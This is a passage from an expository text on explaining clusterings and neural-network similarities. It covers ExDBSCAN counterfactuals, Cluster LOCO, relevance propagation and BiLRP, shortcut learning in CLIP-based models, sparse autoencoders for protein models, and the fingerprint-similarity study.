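A patient may want to know what would have to be different for a program to place them in another group. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would do this. For k-means, that change can be calculated from the centres. In the example of six cells, the boundary is the line where the two counts add up to 5. The smallest change that brings the cell (3,0) to this line is to raise both counts by 1. The two genes therefore matter equally to the grouping, which the decision tree did not show.

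DBSCAN has no centres. Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026), in *ExDBSCAN*, use its definition of a group instead. An object with enough neighbours within the chosen radius, ε, is a core point, and Matthews and colleagues count a new object as a member of a group if it lies within ε of one of the group's core points. To move an object p into another group, their program finds a core point q of that group at a distance d from p, and goes straight towards it until the remaining distance is ε:

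p′ = p + (d − ε)(q − p)/d

If p is at (0,0), q is at (6,8) and ε is 2, then d is 10 and the new position is (4.8, 6.4). The move always works because it places p within ε of a core point.

Some changes are impossible for some people, so they often want several options. The program selects several core points that are close to p but far from one another. It measures the distance between two core points along a chain of neighbouring core points, because two points in a curved group can be close in a straight line but far apart along the group. Users can also rule out changes to a feature such as age.

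Matthews and colleagues found that, on 30 data sets, ExDBSCAN's changes were smaller and more varied than those of other programs that reliably reached the target group. Some programs that searched using a surrogate classifier often failed. One succeeded in only 14% of attempts on a data set of car prices, because the surrogate's boundaries differed from DBSCAN's.

The formula changes every feature in which p and q differ, all in the same proportion. With 2,000 genes, it could slightly change up to 2,000 counts, so someone still has to decide which changes matter. It also assumes that the clustering stays fixed. If a hospital added the altered patient to its data and ran DBSCAN again, the new point could link two groups and merge them. A counterfactual explains why one object is in its group, but a biologist usually wants to know what the group's members have in common.

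### Removing a feature

He and Allen address that question with Cluster LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is a feature). They remove a feature and measure how much worse the groups generalise from one part of the data to another. In its basic version, Cluster LOCO-Split, the steps are:

1. Divide the objects at random into two halves.
2. Cluster each half separately, using all the features.
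3. Train a classifier on the first half to predict an object's group from all the features, and train another without feature j.
4. Use both classifiers to predict the groups of the second half, and compare the predictions with the groups that the clustering found there.

The score of feature j is the rise in error:

Δⱼ = error without j − error with all features

The error is usually the adjusted Rand index with its sign reversed. If the predictions have an index of 0.9 with all features and 0.3 without gene j, the gene's score is −0.3 − (−0.9) = 0.6; if the index stays at 0.9, the score is 0. If the error can be calculated for each object separately, the analyst can also average over one group's members to see which features matter for that group.

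The score works with any clustering method, because it only needs the groups that the method returns. It is also less vulnerable to double dipping than an ordinary test, because the classifier has to predict correctly on objects it has not seen. He and Allen also tried measuring the fall in the silhouette score, but this can misjudge features that separate curved groups.

One comparison of these approaches used simulated data with three curved, interlocking groups. Three features contained information about the groups, and two contained only noise. A suitable clustering method recovered the groups perfectly (an adjusted Rand index of 1), while k-means scored only 0.40. Cluster LOCO-Split, applied to the suitable method, was the only score that separated the three informative features from the noise and ranked them in the right order. Several scores designed for k-means ranked noise features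 highly.

The k-means scores may still have been accurate. If k-means divided the objects partly according to noise, an accurate explanation of its groups should report that. The test by He and Allen measures whether a score finds the features behind the true groups, so it tests the clustering and the explanation together.

### Small random tables

To avoid the drawbacks of dividing the data in half, He and Allen developed a second version, Cluster LOCO-MP, which uses thousands of "minipatches". Each minipatch is a small table of randomly selected objects and features, typically 20% to 50% of each.

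The program clusters every minipatch and matches the group numbers to those from a clustering of the full table. Each object then gets the group to which the minipatches assign it most often. The program also trains a classifier on each minipatch. To predict an object's group, it combines the classifiers from all minipatches that did not contain the object. To score feature j, it repeats the prediction using only those minipatches that also lacked j. The score is the rise in error. Unlike in the split version, the feature is missing from the clustering as well as from the classifier.

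This takes a lot of computing, but less than repeating the full clustering without each feature in turn. If a method's running time grows with the cube of the number of objects, clustering 5,000 minipatches that each contain a fifth of the objects takes as long as 40 full clusterings. Leaving out each of 1,000 features would take 1,000 full clusterings. When analysts want only the most important features, they can use another variant that discards the lower-scoring half in each round until few enough remain.

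He and Allen tested both variants on simulated data with seven groups of 500 objects, ten features that distinguished the groups, and between 10 and 990 noise features. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring features were among the ten that distinguished the groups. With normally distributed groups, Cluster LOCO did about as well as the scores designed for k-means, with a slight drop at 1,000 total features. It was usually the best with skewed or curved groups, although another method matched or beat it on skewed groups when no more than 5% of the features distinguished the groups. The comparison favoured Cluster LOCO somewhat, because He and Allen paired it with whichever clustering method suited the data, while some of the other methods can only explain k-means.

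### Back to the blood cells

For a test on real data, He and Allen used 700 blood cells and 765 genes. The cells came from a larger set that Zheng and colleagues had labeled by type by matching them to purified cells. He and Allen formed ten groups by hierarchical clustering and paired each with the cell type it resembled most. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring genes in each group were known markers of that type.

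They compared the result with two alternatives. One rewrites k-means as a neural network and passes each object's score back through the layers to the genes. The other, which is the usual method, clusters with Louvain and tests each gene for a difference.

| Cell type | Cluster LOCO | Network version of k-means | Test of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory T cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive CD4 T cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
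| Memory CD4 T cells | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Naive CD8 T cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cytotoxic CD8 T cells | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Monocytes | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B cells | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Stem cells | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural killer cells | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Dendritic cells | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Cluster LOCO found 27 known markers in all, against 21 for the test of differences and 16 for the network. Its lists also contained 22 markers of the wrong cell type, against 32 for the test. But it found no known markers for four of the five kinds of T cell, whose groups overlap, and the test did better on dendritic cells.

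The three columns describe three different clusterings, so some of the differences between them come from the groups rather than from the scores. He and Allen acknowledge that their list of markers is incomplete, and that a gene missing from it might be an unrecorded marker. More seriously, a marker is a gene that distinguishes one cell type from others, so a high count shows that a method finds genes that are useful for identifying the groups. It doesn't show that the clustering relied on those genes, which is what Cluster LOCO was designed to measure. Simulations are a better test of that, because the researcher knows which features separate the groups.

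### Two features with the same information

He and Allen acknowledge that the split version of Cluster LOCO can give a score of zero to features that determine the groups. Suppose the groups depend on one gene, and the table contains that gene twice. When the program removes either copy, the classifier predicts just as well from the other. Both copies therefore score zero, although removing them together would make prediction impossible.

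A zero correctly shows that the classifier doesn't need that particular column, but it is misleading about what formed the groups. If 100 cells lie close to each corner of the earlier rectangle, (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3), k-means splits them left from right. That split gives a total squared distance from cells to their group's center of about 9 for every four cells, against 16 for splitting bottom from top. Adding a copy of the second coordinate to the table makes differences in that coordinate count twice. The total for the left-right split then doubles to 18, while the total for the bottom-top split stays at 16, so k-means splits the cells bottom from top instead.

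The extra copy increased the feature's influence and changed the whole grouping, and leaving out either copy and clustering again would change it back. But Cluster LOCO-Split now gives both copies a score of zero, because it removes a feature only from the classifier and keeps the groups as they were.

This matters for gene data, where many genes rise and fall together. Minipatches are meant to help, because a minipatch that lacks one copy will often lack the other too. Suppose each minipatch contains 20% of the features and can predict the groups only if it includes the important gene or a copy of it. If the gene has no copy, 20% of all minipatches can predict the groups, but none of those without the gene can, so the loss is 20 percentage points. If the gene has a copy, about 36% of all minipatches include at least one of the two, and 20% of those that lack the first still include the second.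 The loss is then 16 points, so each copy gets four fifths of the score it would have had on its own.

The protection weakens as the number of copies grows. With ten identical genes, removing one lowers the share of useful minipatches by only 2.7 percentage points. These figures are only a guide, because the program scores the combined prediction of all the minipatches. If the useful ones determine that prediction even when they make up just 20% of the total, losing some of them may not change it, and both copies could again score close to zero.

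He and Allen write that the minipatch version is no longer sensitive to correlated features. Their simulations partly support this, since some of the simulated features were correlated and the method still found most of the real ones. But they did not test exact copies or large sets of nearly identical genes. An analyst who suspects such a set can remove all its genes at once and score them as a unit, which avoids the problem but doesn't distinguish between them. If two genes are always active together, the table can't show which one matters to the cell. To find out, a biologist would have to switch one off and leave the other on.

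## How can one find out what a neural network treats as similar?

When the features are genes, a biologist can at least choose a named gene to switch off. Individual pixels are less useful as features because the same pixel can show different parts of the body in different X-rays. A lung, for example, may lie further left in one image than in the next. Scientists therefore usually have a neural network compute an embedding for each image, and treat two images as similar when their embeddings are similar. To explain why images were grouped together, they have to trace that similarity back through the network.

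### How contrastive training makes an embedding

Many of these networks learn by contrastive training, which needs no labels for the groups. SimCLR, a well-known version, makes two altered copies of every image by cropping it at random, shifting its colours and blurring it. It then adjusts the network so that copies of the same image get similar embeddings and copies of different images get dissimilar ones.

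The usual measure of similarity, s, is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. For a copy i with partner j, training tries to reduce

−log( exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) )

where τ is a constant that the programmers choose and the sum runs over all the other copies, including j. The fraction is a share, much like the shares in t-SNE. If τ is 0.5 and a copy has a similarity of 1 to its partner and 0 to two unrelated copies, the partner's share is 7.39/9.39, or 79%. Training pushes this share towards 100%.

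The programmers choose what counts as a pair, and their choice affects what the network learns to ignore. CLIP, a general-purpose image network from OpenAI, learned from pictures on the internet paired with their captions. PubMedCLIP is CLIP with further training on medical scans and their captions. Other researchers have paired prints from different fingers of the same person.

The individual numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret on their own, because the training formula depends only on similarities. Suppose two images have the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose dot product is 6. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (1.4, 2.8) and (−1.4, 2.8), and the dot product is still 6. A network whose last step is a weighted sum could produce either pair, and both would get the same score from the formula. Even if the first number measured lung disease before the rotation, it would afterwards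 be a mixture of lung disease and whatever the second number measured.

### From an output back to the pixels

A saliency map shows how much one output of a network would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Take a network with two pixels, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and two units between the pixels and the output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 4
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 2
y = h₁ + 2h₂ = 8

If the first pixel is brightened slightly, y rises by three times that amount. If the second is brightened instead, y falls by the amount of the brightening. The saliency map would colour the pixels by these slopes, 3 and −1, or by their squares. But slopes measure the effect of a small change, not how much each pixel contributed to the 8. A pixel with the value 0 can have a steep slope even though it added nothing to the output. Slopes also become erratic in networks with many layers, and some saliency maps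 mislead in other ways.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output itself. It starts with all the relevance at the output and works backwards, giving each unit a part in proportion to what it contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that unit k has already received. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each contributed 4 to the output, so each receives 4. The 4 at h₁ splits into 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. At h₂ the pixels contributed 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so the 4 splits into 6 and −2. The first pixel ends up with 9 and the second with −1, which add up to 8.

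Researchers often use a variant that gives extra weight to positive connections, because this makes the results less noisy. If the variant doubles every positive weight, the 4 at h₂ splits into 4.8 and −0.8. The totals are 7.8 and 0.2, so the second pixel now appears to support the output slightly instead of opposing it. Both versions divide the same 8 from the same network, so the analyst's choice of rule can decide the sign of a small contribution.

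### k-means as a small network

k-means has no layers, so relevance propagation doesn't apply to it directly. But Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, showed that it can be rewritten as a network that returns exactly the same groups, without any retraining. To test whether an object x belongs to group c, the first layer compares its squared distance to the centre μ of each other group k with its squared distance to the centre of c:

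hₖ = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μₖ)·x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The squares of x cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in an ordinary network. The second layer takes the smallest hₖ. If this value is positive, the object is closer to the centre of c than to any other group's centre. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022), which applies the method to the stock market, points out that the analyst needs one such network for each group.

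The earlier example of six cells had group centres at (1,1) and (4,4), and the cell (3,0) belonged to the first group. Its score is −6 × 3 − 6 × 0 + 30 = 12, which is the difference between its squared distances to the two centres, 17 and 5. The simplest propagation rule treats the constant as an extra input and assigns −18 to the first gene, 0 to the second and 30 to the constant. The second gene's low count keeps the cell in the group, but the 0 suggests that this gene didn't matter.

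The rule goes wrong here because it measures every count from zero. If the analyst measures from the point halfway between the centres, (2.5, 2.5), the first gene gets −6 × 0.5 = −3 and the second gets −6 × −2.5 = 15. These also add up to 12, and they match the difference that each gene makes to the squared distances. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that there are many possible reference points and that zero can be far from the data.

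When k-means runs on embeddings, the two new layers sit on top of the network that computed the embeddings, so one can trace the relevance back to the pixels. The second layer passes most of the relevance through the nearest competing group. For one handwritten 3, the relevant pixels were in two areas at the left edge, and filling these in would turn the 3 into an 8.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested such explanations by replacing the pixels one by one, starting with the most relevant, and recording how fast the score for the group fell. Their method did better than saliency maps. Two much slower methods did better still, but they had an advantage because they used the same reference point as the test.

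Kauffmann and colleagues also clustered messages from 20 online discussion groups. By a standard measure, only 45% of the messages fitted their cluster. Yet two messages from different groups were put in the same cluster because of words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant". Kauffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the clusters were better than their score. They may be right, but one can't tell from a few well-chosen pairs of messages how many of the clusters make sense.

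### Dividing a similarity among pairs of features

The similarity between two images can come from a part of one combined with a part of the other. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) therefore divided the similarity score among pairs of features. They called their method BiLRP and applied it to scans of historical astronomical tables.

Suppose a network receives only two features of an X-ray, the amount of printed text and the amount of shadow on the lung. The first number of the embedding is text plus shadow, and the second is text alone. Image A has a text value of 3 and a shadow value of 1, so its embedding is (4, 3). Image B has a text value of 2 and a shadow value of 1, so its embedding is (3, 2). Their similarity is 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 18.

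The first product, 4 × 3, is (3 + 1) × (2 + 1). Multiplying this out gives 6 for text with text, 3 for A's text with B's shadow, 2 for A's shadow with B's text, and 1 for shadow with shadow. The second product adds another 6 for text with text. The full division is:

| | Text in B | Shadow in B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in A | 12 | 3 |
| Shadow in A | 2 | 1 |

Two thirds of the similarity comes from both images having text.

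For a real network, BiLRP uses relevance propagation to divide each number in the embedding among the pixels, separately for each image. It then multiplies each pixel's part in one image by each pixel's part in the other, and adds up the products for each pair of pixels over all the numbers in the embedding. Eberle and colleagues proved that the totals for all the pairs add up exactly to the similarity if the network consists of units like those in the two-pixel example, with no added constants. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so researchers combine the pixels into patches and draw lines only between the pairs of patches that contribute most. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes an extension to networks that compare texts.

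### X-rays that matched because of their labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in networks that many other scientists build on (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few scans of infected people and combined whatever they could find. Kauffmann and colleagues imitated this by combining two collections. The first was a large one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which every image was negative because it predated the pandemic. The second was a public collection on GitHub from many hospitals, with 342 positive and 193 negative images. They computed embeddings with PubMedCLIP and trained a simple classifier on them to recognise COVID-19.

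The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on new patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative images classified correctly. A classifier that recognised only the source of an image, and called everything from GitHub positive and everything from the NIH negative, would have scored 82%, because all the positive images came from GitHub and most of the negative ones from the NIH. The test set had 70 positive images, 45 negative ones from the NIH and 25 negative ones from GitHub.

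The actual classifier got every NIH image right, but it misclassified 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images as positive. That is 40%, though with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even 20% would be a serious problem in a hospital.

When Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-positive images, they found that PubMedCLIP treated the images as similar because of text printed on the scans rather than because of the lungs. They didn't need to know the source of any image, whereas an analyst who compares error rates between sources must first suspect that the source matters and have a record of it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by the institute where several of the researchers work, explains that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

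Kauffmann and colleagues think the text also explains the false alarms. The classifier had learned to associate negative results with the kind of markings found on NIH scans, often in the upper right corner. Negative scans from GitHub had different markings, so it often classified them as positive. This explanation is plausible, but a more direct test would be to remove the markings and see whether the false alarms disappear. The two collections could also differ in other ways that the embedding preserves, such as the type of scanner.

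### Trucks, fish and factory defects

Kauffmann and colleagues tested the effect of a shortcut more directly using ordinary photographs. They used CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which, like SimCLR, learns from altered copies of images, and compared them with a network trained with labels. They trained classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced much of CLIP's similarity to a small text logo in the lower left corner. For fish, it traced the similarity to the people holding them, especially their faces in CLIP and their bodies in SimCLR and BarlowTwins. Kauffmann and colleagues then added the logo to every truck photograph and separated the fish photographs with people from those without. These are the percentages that the classifiers got right:

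| Network | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing because the photographs were identical except for the logo and only CLIP got clearly worse. In more than half of its errors, CLIP mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the five internal signals that responded most to text, CLIP classified 85.0% of the photographs with logos correctly, and its accuracy on the originals did not fall. Removing 20 signals lowered accuracy on both sets to 81.2%, so those signals evidently carried useful information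 as well.

The fish result is weaker. SimCLR's accuracy fell just as much on photographs without people, so the presence of people can't fully explain the drop. Only BarlowTwins did clearly worse on photographs with people than on those without. The errors on photographs with people are better evidence. In more than 70% of these errors, SimCLR and BarlowTwins guessed one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels.

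Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a program that inspects factory products for defects. It stores photographs of good products and raises an alarm when the squared distance, over all pixels, between a new photograph and the nearest stored one is too large. They judged the program by its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of defects that the program finds. They kept only the five products, including bottles and pills, on which it scored at least about 0.9.

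They then calculated how much each pixel contributed to an alarm, and how much of that contribution came from coarse and fine patterns in the image. Part of the distance from the stored photographs came from fine grain across the image, such as the texture of wood, that was unrelated to the defects. When they shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths away this grain, the average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Without the grain, everything was closer to the stored photographs, so fewer products crossed the threshold for an alarm. Blurring all images from the start raised the score to 0.93 on the smoother photographs.

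### Is the training method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. When SimCLR crops a photograph twice, a person in the middle is likely to appear in both copies. The network can then match the copies by the person alone, without learning much about the fish. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and any text or face in the image helps. A network trained with labels might learn to ignore irrelevant grain, but the inspection program has no step in which it could learn this.

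A logo that affected CLIP had no such effect on SimCLR, which supports this argument. But CLIP also learned from different images, so the difference could come from the training method, the data or both. A stricter test would train networks with several methods on the same images, then repeat the training with the same methods on different images.

Even if the argument is right, the data still determine how much harm a shortcut does. An embedding that responds to people helps find people, but it misleads a fish classifier because people hold some kinds of fish more often than others. Kauffmann and colleagues had themselves combined X-rays from two sources in a way that made the source a good clue to the diagnosis.

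Their argument does suggest a check for scientists who train their own embeddings. They can list the features that would be enough to match the training pairs and ask whether any are irrelevant to their research question. For example, if every pair consists of two images from the same microscope slide, the network could match them by stain colour.

### Matching a network to known quantities

Relevance propagation identifies places in an image, but a physicist may want to know which physical quantity the network uses there. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretation as translating what a model has learned into a language people understand. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) did this by looking for known kinds of quantity that lead to the same decisions as the network.

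One study examined jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A fast W boson can produce a jet with two dense cores, while an ordinary quark or gluon usually produces a jet with one. Given one simulated jet of each kind, a network that used images of the jets ranked the W jet higher 95.31% of the time. A small network that combined six quantities physicists had designed for this purpose did so 95.04% of the time. The difference was small but too consistent to be chance, so the image network was apparently using information that the six quantities did not capture.

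To find it, Faucett and colleagues took these steps:

1. Collect pairs of jets that the image network and the six quantities rank in opposite orders.
2. For each of 7,545 candidate quantities, calculate how often it ranks these pairs in the same order as the image network.
3. Add the best candidate to the six quantities and train the small network again.

Each candidate multiplies the momentum in different parts of the jet by the angles between them, then adds up the products. The best one emphasised energetic particles separated by small angles, a combination that physicists had overlooked for this task. With it, the small network ranked 95.28% of the pairs correctly, matching the image network within the margin of error.

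This doesn't mean that the two networks work the same way. They still ranked about 3% of pairs differently, nearly the same share as before the seventh quantity was added. Some of that disagreement may come only from the networks' random starting values, so it would help to know how often two image networks disagree when they differ only in those values.

The seventh quantity also had alternatives that performed almost as well. It agreed with the image network on 62.07% of the disputed pairs, while a simple count of the parts of the jet that contained any signal agreed on 62.05%. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the seventh quantity describes W jets more precisely, that the count describes ordinary jets more precisely, and that both improve the decisions equally. As with two genes that are always active together, the data don't show which one the network used.

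The image network was still a useful guide. When Faucett and colleagues started again with only the mass and momentum of the jets, they needed seven candidates to match the network. When they searched for candidates that corrected errors, without using the network, they stalled at about 95.1%. Some pairs are too ambiguous for any method to rank correctly, and the effort spent on those was wasted.

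The method can only find quantities that are on the list. Four of the six original quantities are ratios built from candidates, and the search might have missed them if physicists hadn't already defined them. A list that is likely to be complete is much harder to write for cells or proteins.

### Splitting an embedding into components

A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. *PairSAE* (2026) gives the common form:

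h = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dh + c

Here x is the embedding, h is the list of component values, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ turns negative values into zeros, and some versions keep only the largest values. Training sets the weight tables E and D and the constants b and c so that x̂ is as close to x as possible while most of h stays at zero.

An embedding can have more components than numbers because the components are rarely active together. Three components can share an embedding of two numbers if they point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An embedding of about (−1, 1.73) is then twice the second component, which one can't tell from either number alone.

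Biologists have mostly tried this on protein language models, which learn by guessing hidden amino acids in the sequences that make up proteins. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) expands the 320 numbers that a small model computes for each amino acid into 10,240 components, and examines whether some of these components correspond to the protein's local shape.

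To check what a component means, researchers compare the positions where it is active with annotations in a database. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used 476 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot and about 31 million amino acids. For a large model, 233 of the concepts (48.9%) had at least one matching component. For a small model, 15% or 20% did, depending on the type of autoencoder.

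A match required an F1 score above 0.5, which is fairly lenient. A component that is active at every instance of a binding site can pass even if almost two thirds of the places where it is active are something else. The figure of 48.9% is also a share of the concepts, not of the components. The large model had 20,480 components and at most 2,677 matches between a component and a concept, so at least 87% of the components matched nothing on the list. Some of these may represent biology that nobody has annotated and others may be meaningless, but the comparison with Swiss-Prot can't distinguish the two.

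Some researchers have language models write the descriptions instead. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 components of a large protein model, linking 2,984 to places where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalysis. A procedure that describes every component can't show how many have no clear meaning, just as k-means can't show that there are no groups. The descriptions would need testing on proteins that the agents hadn't seen.

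*ProtSAE* (2025) uses the annotations during training to steer components towards known concepts. This should make the components easier to interpret, but their agreement with the annotations then comes partly from this steering, so it is weaker evidence that the original model had separated the concepts by itself.

There is less to report on genomes and cells. According to *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), components of the DNA model Evo 2 correlate with known parts of genes, such as exons and introns, and with short sequences where regulatory proteins attach. The main finding of *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) is that the components of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, are much better at reflecting which genes belong together than which genes control others.

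A correlation with an annotation doesn't show that the model uses the component. Researchers can test this by changing the component and seeing what happens to the output. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* describes an experiment in which Parsan and colleagues did this. They changed how much of a protein's surface was exposed, as they had intended, while the predicted structure stayed intact. This is better evidence about the model than a correlation, but the protein existed only as a prediction. A laboratory would have to make it to find out whether the real protein behaves the same way.

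## What did it take to trace learned associations in real studies?

In three well-known studies, of fingerprints, tumour DNA and photographs of the eye, a trained model found a pattern that specialists had not expected. Scientists then had to work out what each model had detected. Looking inside the model gave them useful hints, but most of the firm answers came from altering the data or going back to the raw measurements.

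### Different fingers of the same person

Investigators normally match a fingerprint only with another print of the same finger. If a burglar leaves a right index fingerprint at one house and a left thumbprint at another, the usual methods can't link the two. Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, trained a neural network to link prints from different fingers of the same person. Gabe Guo was an undergraduate with no background in forensics. He told Science Friday's *Is Each Fingerprint On Your Hand Unique?* (2024) that he took up the problem after a professor he knew wondered whether prints that grow from the same genes must have something in common.

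The network turns each print into an embedding of 512 numbers. It learns from sets of three prints: a print a, another print p from the same person, and a print n from someone else. Training tries to reduce

max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2, 0)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. If a is 0.7 from p and 0.8 from n, the result is 0.1. It reaches zero once the stranger's print is at least 0.2 farther away than the same person's. Guo and colleagues first used 525,000 artificial prints to teach the network what fingerprints look like, then 53,315 real prints from 927 people.

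They tested the network on 133 other people and always compared different fingers. Prints from the same person were closer together on average (p < 0.0001), and this held for every combination of fingers, even from different hands. The network's accuracy on a single pair is less clear. *AI Discovers That Not Every Fingerprint Is Unique* (Evarts, 2024), an announcement from Columbia University, gives 77%, where guessing would score 50%. *Automating Detective Work*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes a figure of 85% to Guo. The network does better when it can compare several pairs of prints, which may explain the higher figure.

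The p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats every pair of prints as separate evidence, but thousands of prints came from few people, only 20 in one of the three test sets. The network also worked on 23 people whose prints came from an experiment not used in its training, which is more convincing, although the similarity was weaker there.

### Ruling out the scanner

Two prints from one person may have been recorded by the same scanner, on the same day, with the same background and hand pressure. A network could learn to match them by any of these similarities, not only by their ridges, just as PubMedCLIP matched X-rays by their printed text.

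Guo and colleagues therefore required the two prints from one person to come from different sampling events, meaning a different device or a different way of taking the print. They also took all three prints in each training set from the same collection, because otherwise the stranger's print would often have had a different background and the network could have rejected it for that reason alone. Finally, they checked whether anyone appeared in both the training and the test data. One test collection was a trial run for a training collection. The institute that made both thought an overlap highly unlikely, but a search with standard matching software found one person in both, whom the researchers removed.

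These controls make the scanner an unlikely explanation, but they don't show what the network used. To find out, Guo and colleagues made versions of the prints that each kept only some of the information, and trained a new network on each version. They used prints from 160 people for training and from 20 others for testing.

| Version of the print | What it keeps | How well the network matched fingers |
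|---|---|---|
| Original image | Everything | Best |
| Black-and-white image | The ridges, without shades of grey | Almost as well |
| Orientation map | The direction of the ridges, without their thickness | Almost as well |
| Density map | How closely the ridges are packed | Clearly worse |
| Minutiae map | The points where ridges end or fork | Barely better than guessing |

The black-and-white images rule out brightness and most of the background. The orientation maps also discard the width of the ridges, yet most of the signal remains. Examiners and matching programs rely on minutiae more than on anything else, so the result for these points surprised Guo and colleagues. They suggest that minutiae are useful for recognising one finger because they are so rare, and that this rarity also keeps them from recurring on the person's other fingers. It is also possible that this kind of network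 learns poorly from a map of scattered points, in which case the minutiae could contain more information than it found.

A saliency map highlighted the places where the ridges change direction most sharply, many of them near the centre of the print. This is consistent with the retraining results and adds a location, which the retraining could not provide.

An orientation map could still reflect an irrelevant habit, since someone who always puts their fingers down at a slant would leave slanted ridges on every scanner. Guo and colleagues rotated the training prints at random, which should have discouraged the network from using the slant, but they did not test this separately.

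They also left open how much of the similarity comes from the familiar types of print, such as loops, whorls and arches. If a person with a whorl on one finger is more likely to have whorls on the others, a network could do better than chance by recognising whorls. Guo and colleagues answer with examples of correct matches between prints of different types, which show that type isn't the whole explanation but not how much of it type accounts for. A stricter test would measure how far accuracy falls when all three prints in each set have the same type.

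### Rejections and objections

Guo and colleagues first sent their paper to a forensics journal. Evarts reports that the reviewer and editor rejected it because "It is well known that every fingerprint is unique". This is a poor reason, because unique prints can still resemble one another, just as two sisters' faces differ but are usually more alike than two strangers' faces. Columbia's headline also confused resemblance with identity when it announced that not every fingerprint is unique.

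*Science Advances* also rejected the paper at first. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Guo and colleagues responded by looking further into what the network was using, and so discovered the role of the ridges near the centre. Guo's adviser, Hod Lipson, appealed, and the journal accepted the paper in December 2023, almost nine months after receiving it.

Some experts thought the finding was true but old. Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist in Lausanne, told CNN that specialists had long known about correlations between one person's prints. Simon Cole, a criminologist in California, said much the same. Guo replied to Science Friday that others had only suspected the similarity, and that nobody had measured it, identified its source or built a program to use it. The paper itself cites earlier evidence that genes influence the pattern of a print, so the resemblance was not a complete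 surprise. The paper adds the measurement and the result about orientation.

Arun Ross, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, had a different objection. All prints consist of the same few elements, he told Communications of the ACM, so "I can always find features that make my fingerprint look like yours". With the right selection, one could also find a correlation with a stranger on another continent. Guo and colleagues measured the similarity on people whose prints they had not used to choose the features, so a feature that made strangers look equally alike would have lowered the score. Ross's objection would be a serious problem if they had used the same prints for both steps.

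The practical benefit is less certain. Guo and colleagues estimate that with two prints from each of two crime scenes, the network could reduce a list of 1,000 suspects to about 40 likelier ones. With only a single pair of prints, a network that was wrong about 23% of innocent people would leave about 230 of them on the list. The estimate also counts only how many people the police would have to follow up for each true match. A real list may contain only one culprit, and if the network fails to match that person, a shorter list makes the search worse. Guo and colleagues say the network isn't accurate enough to decide a case in court.

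### A shrimp virus in adrenal tumours

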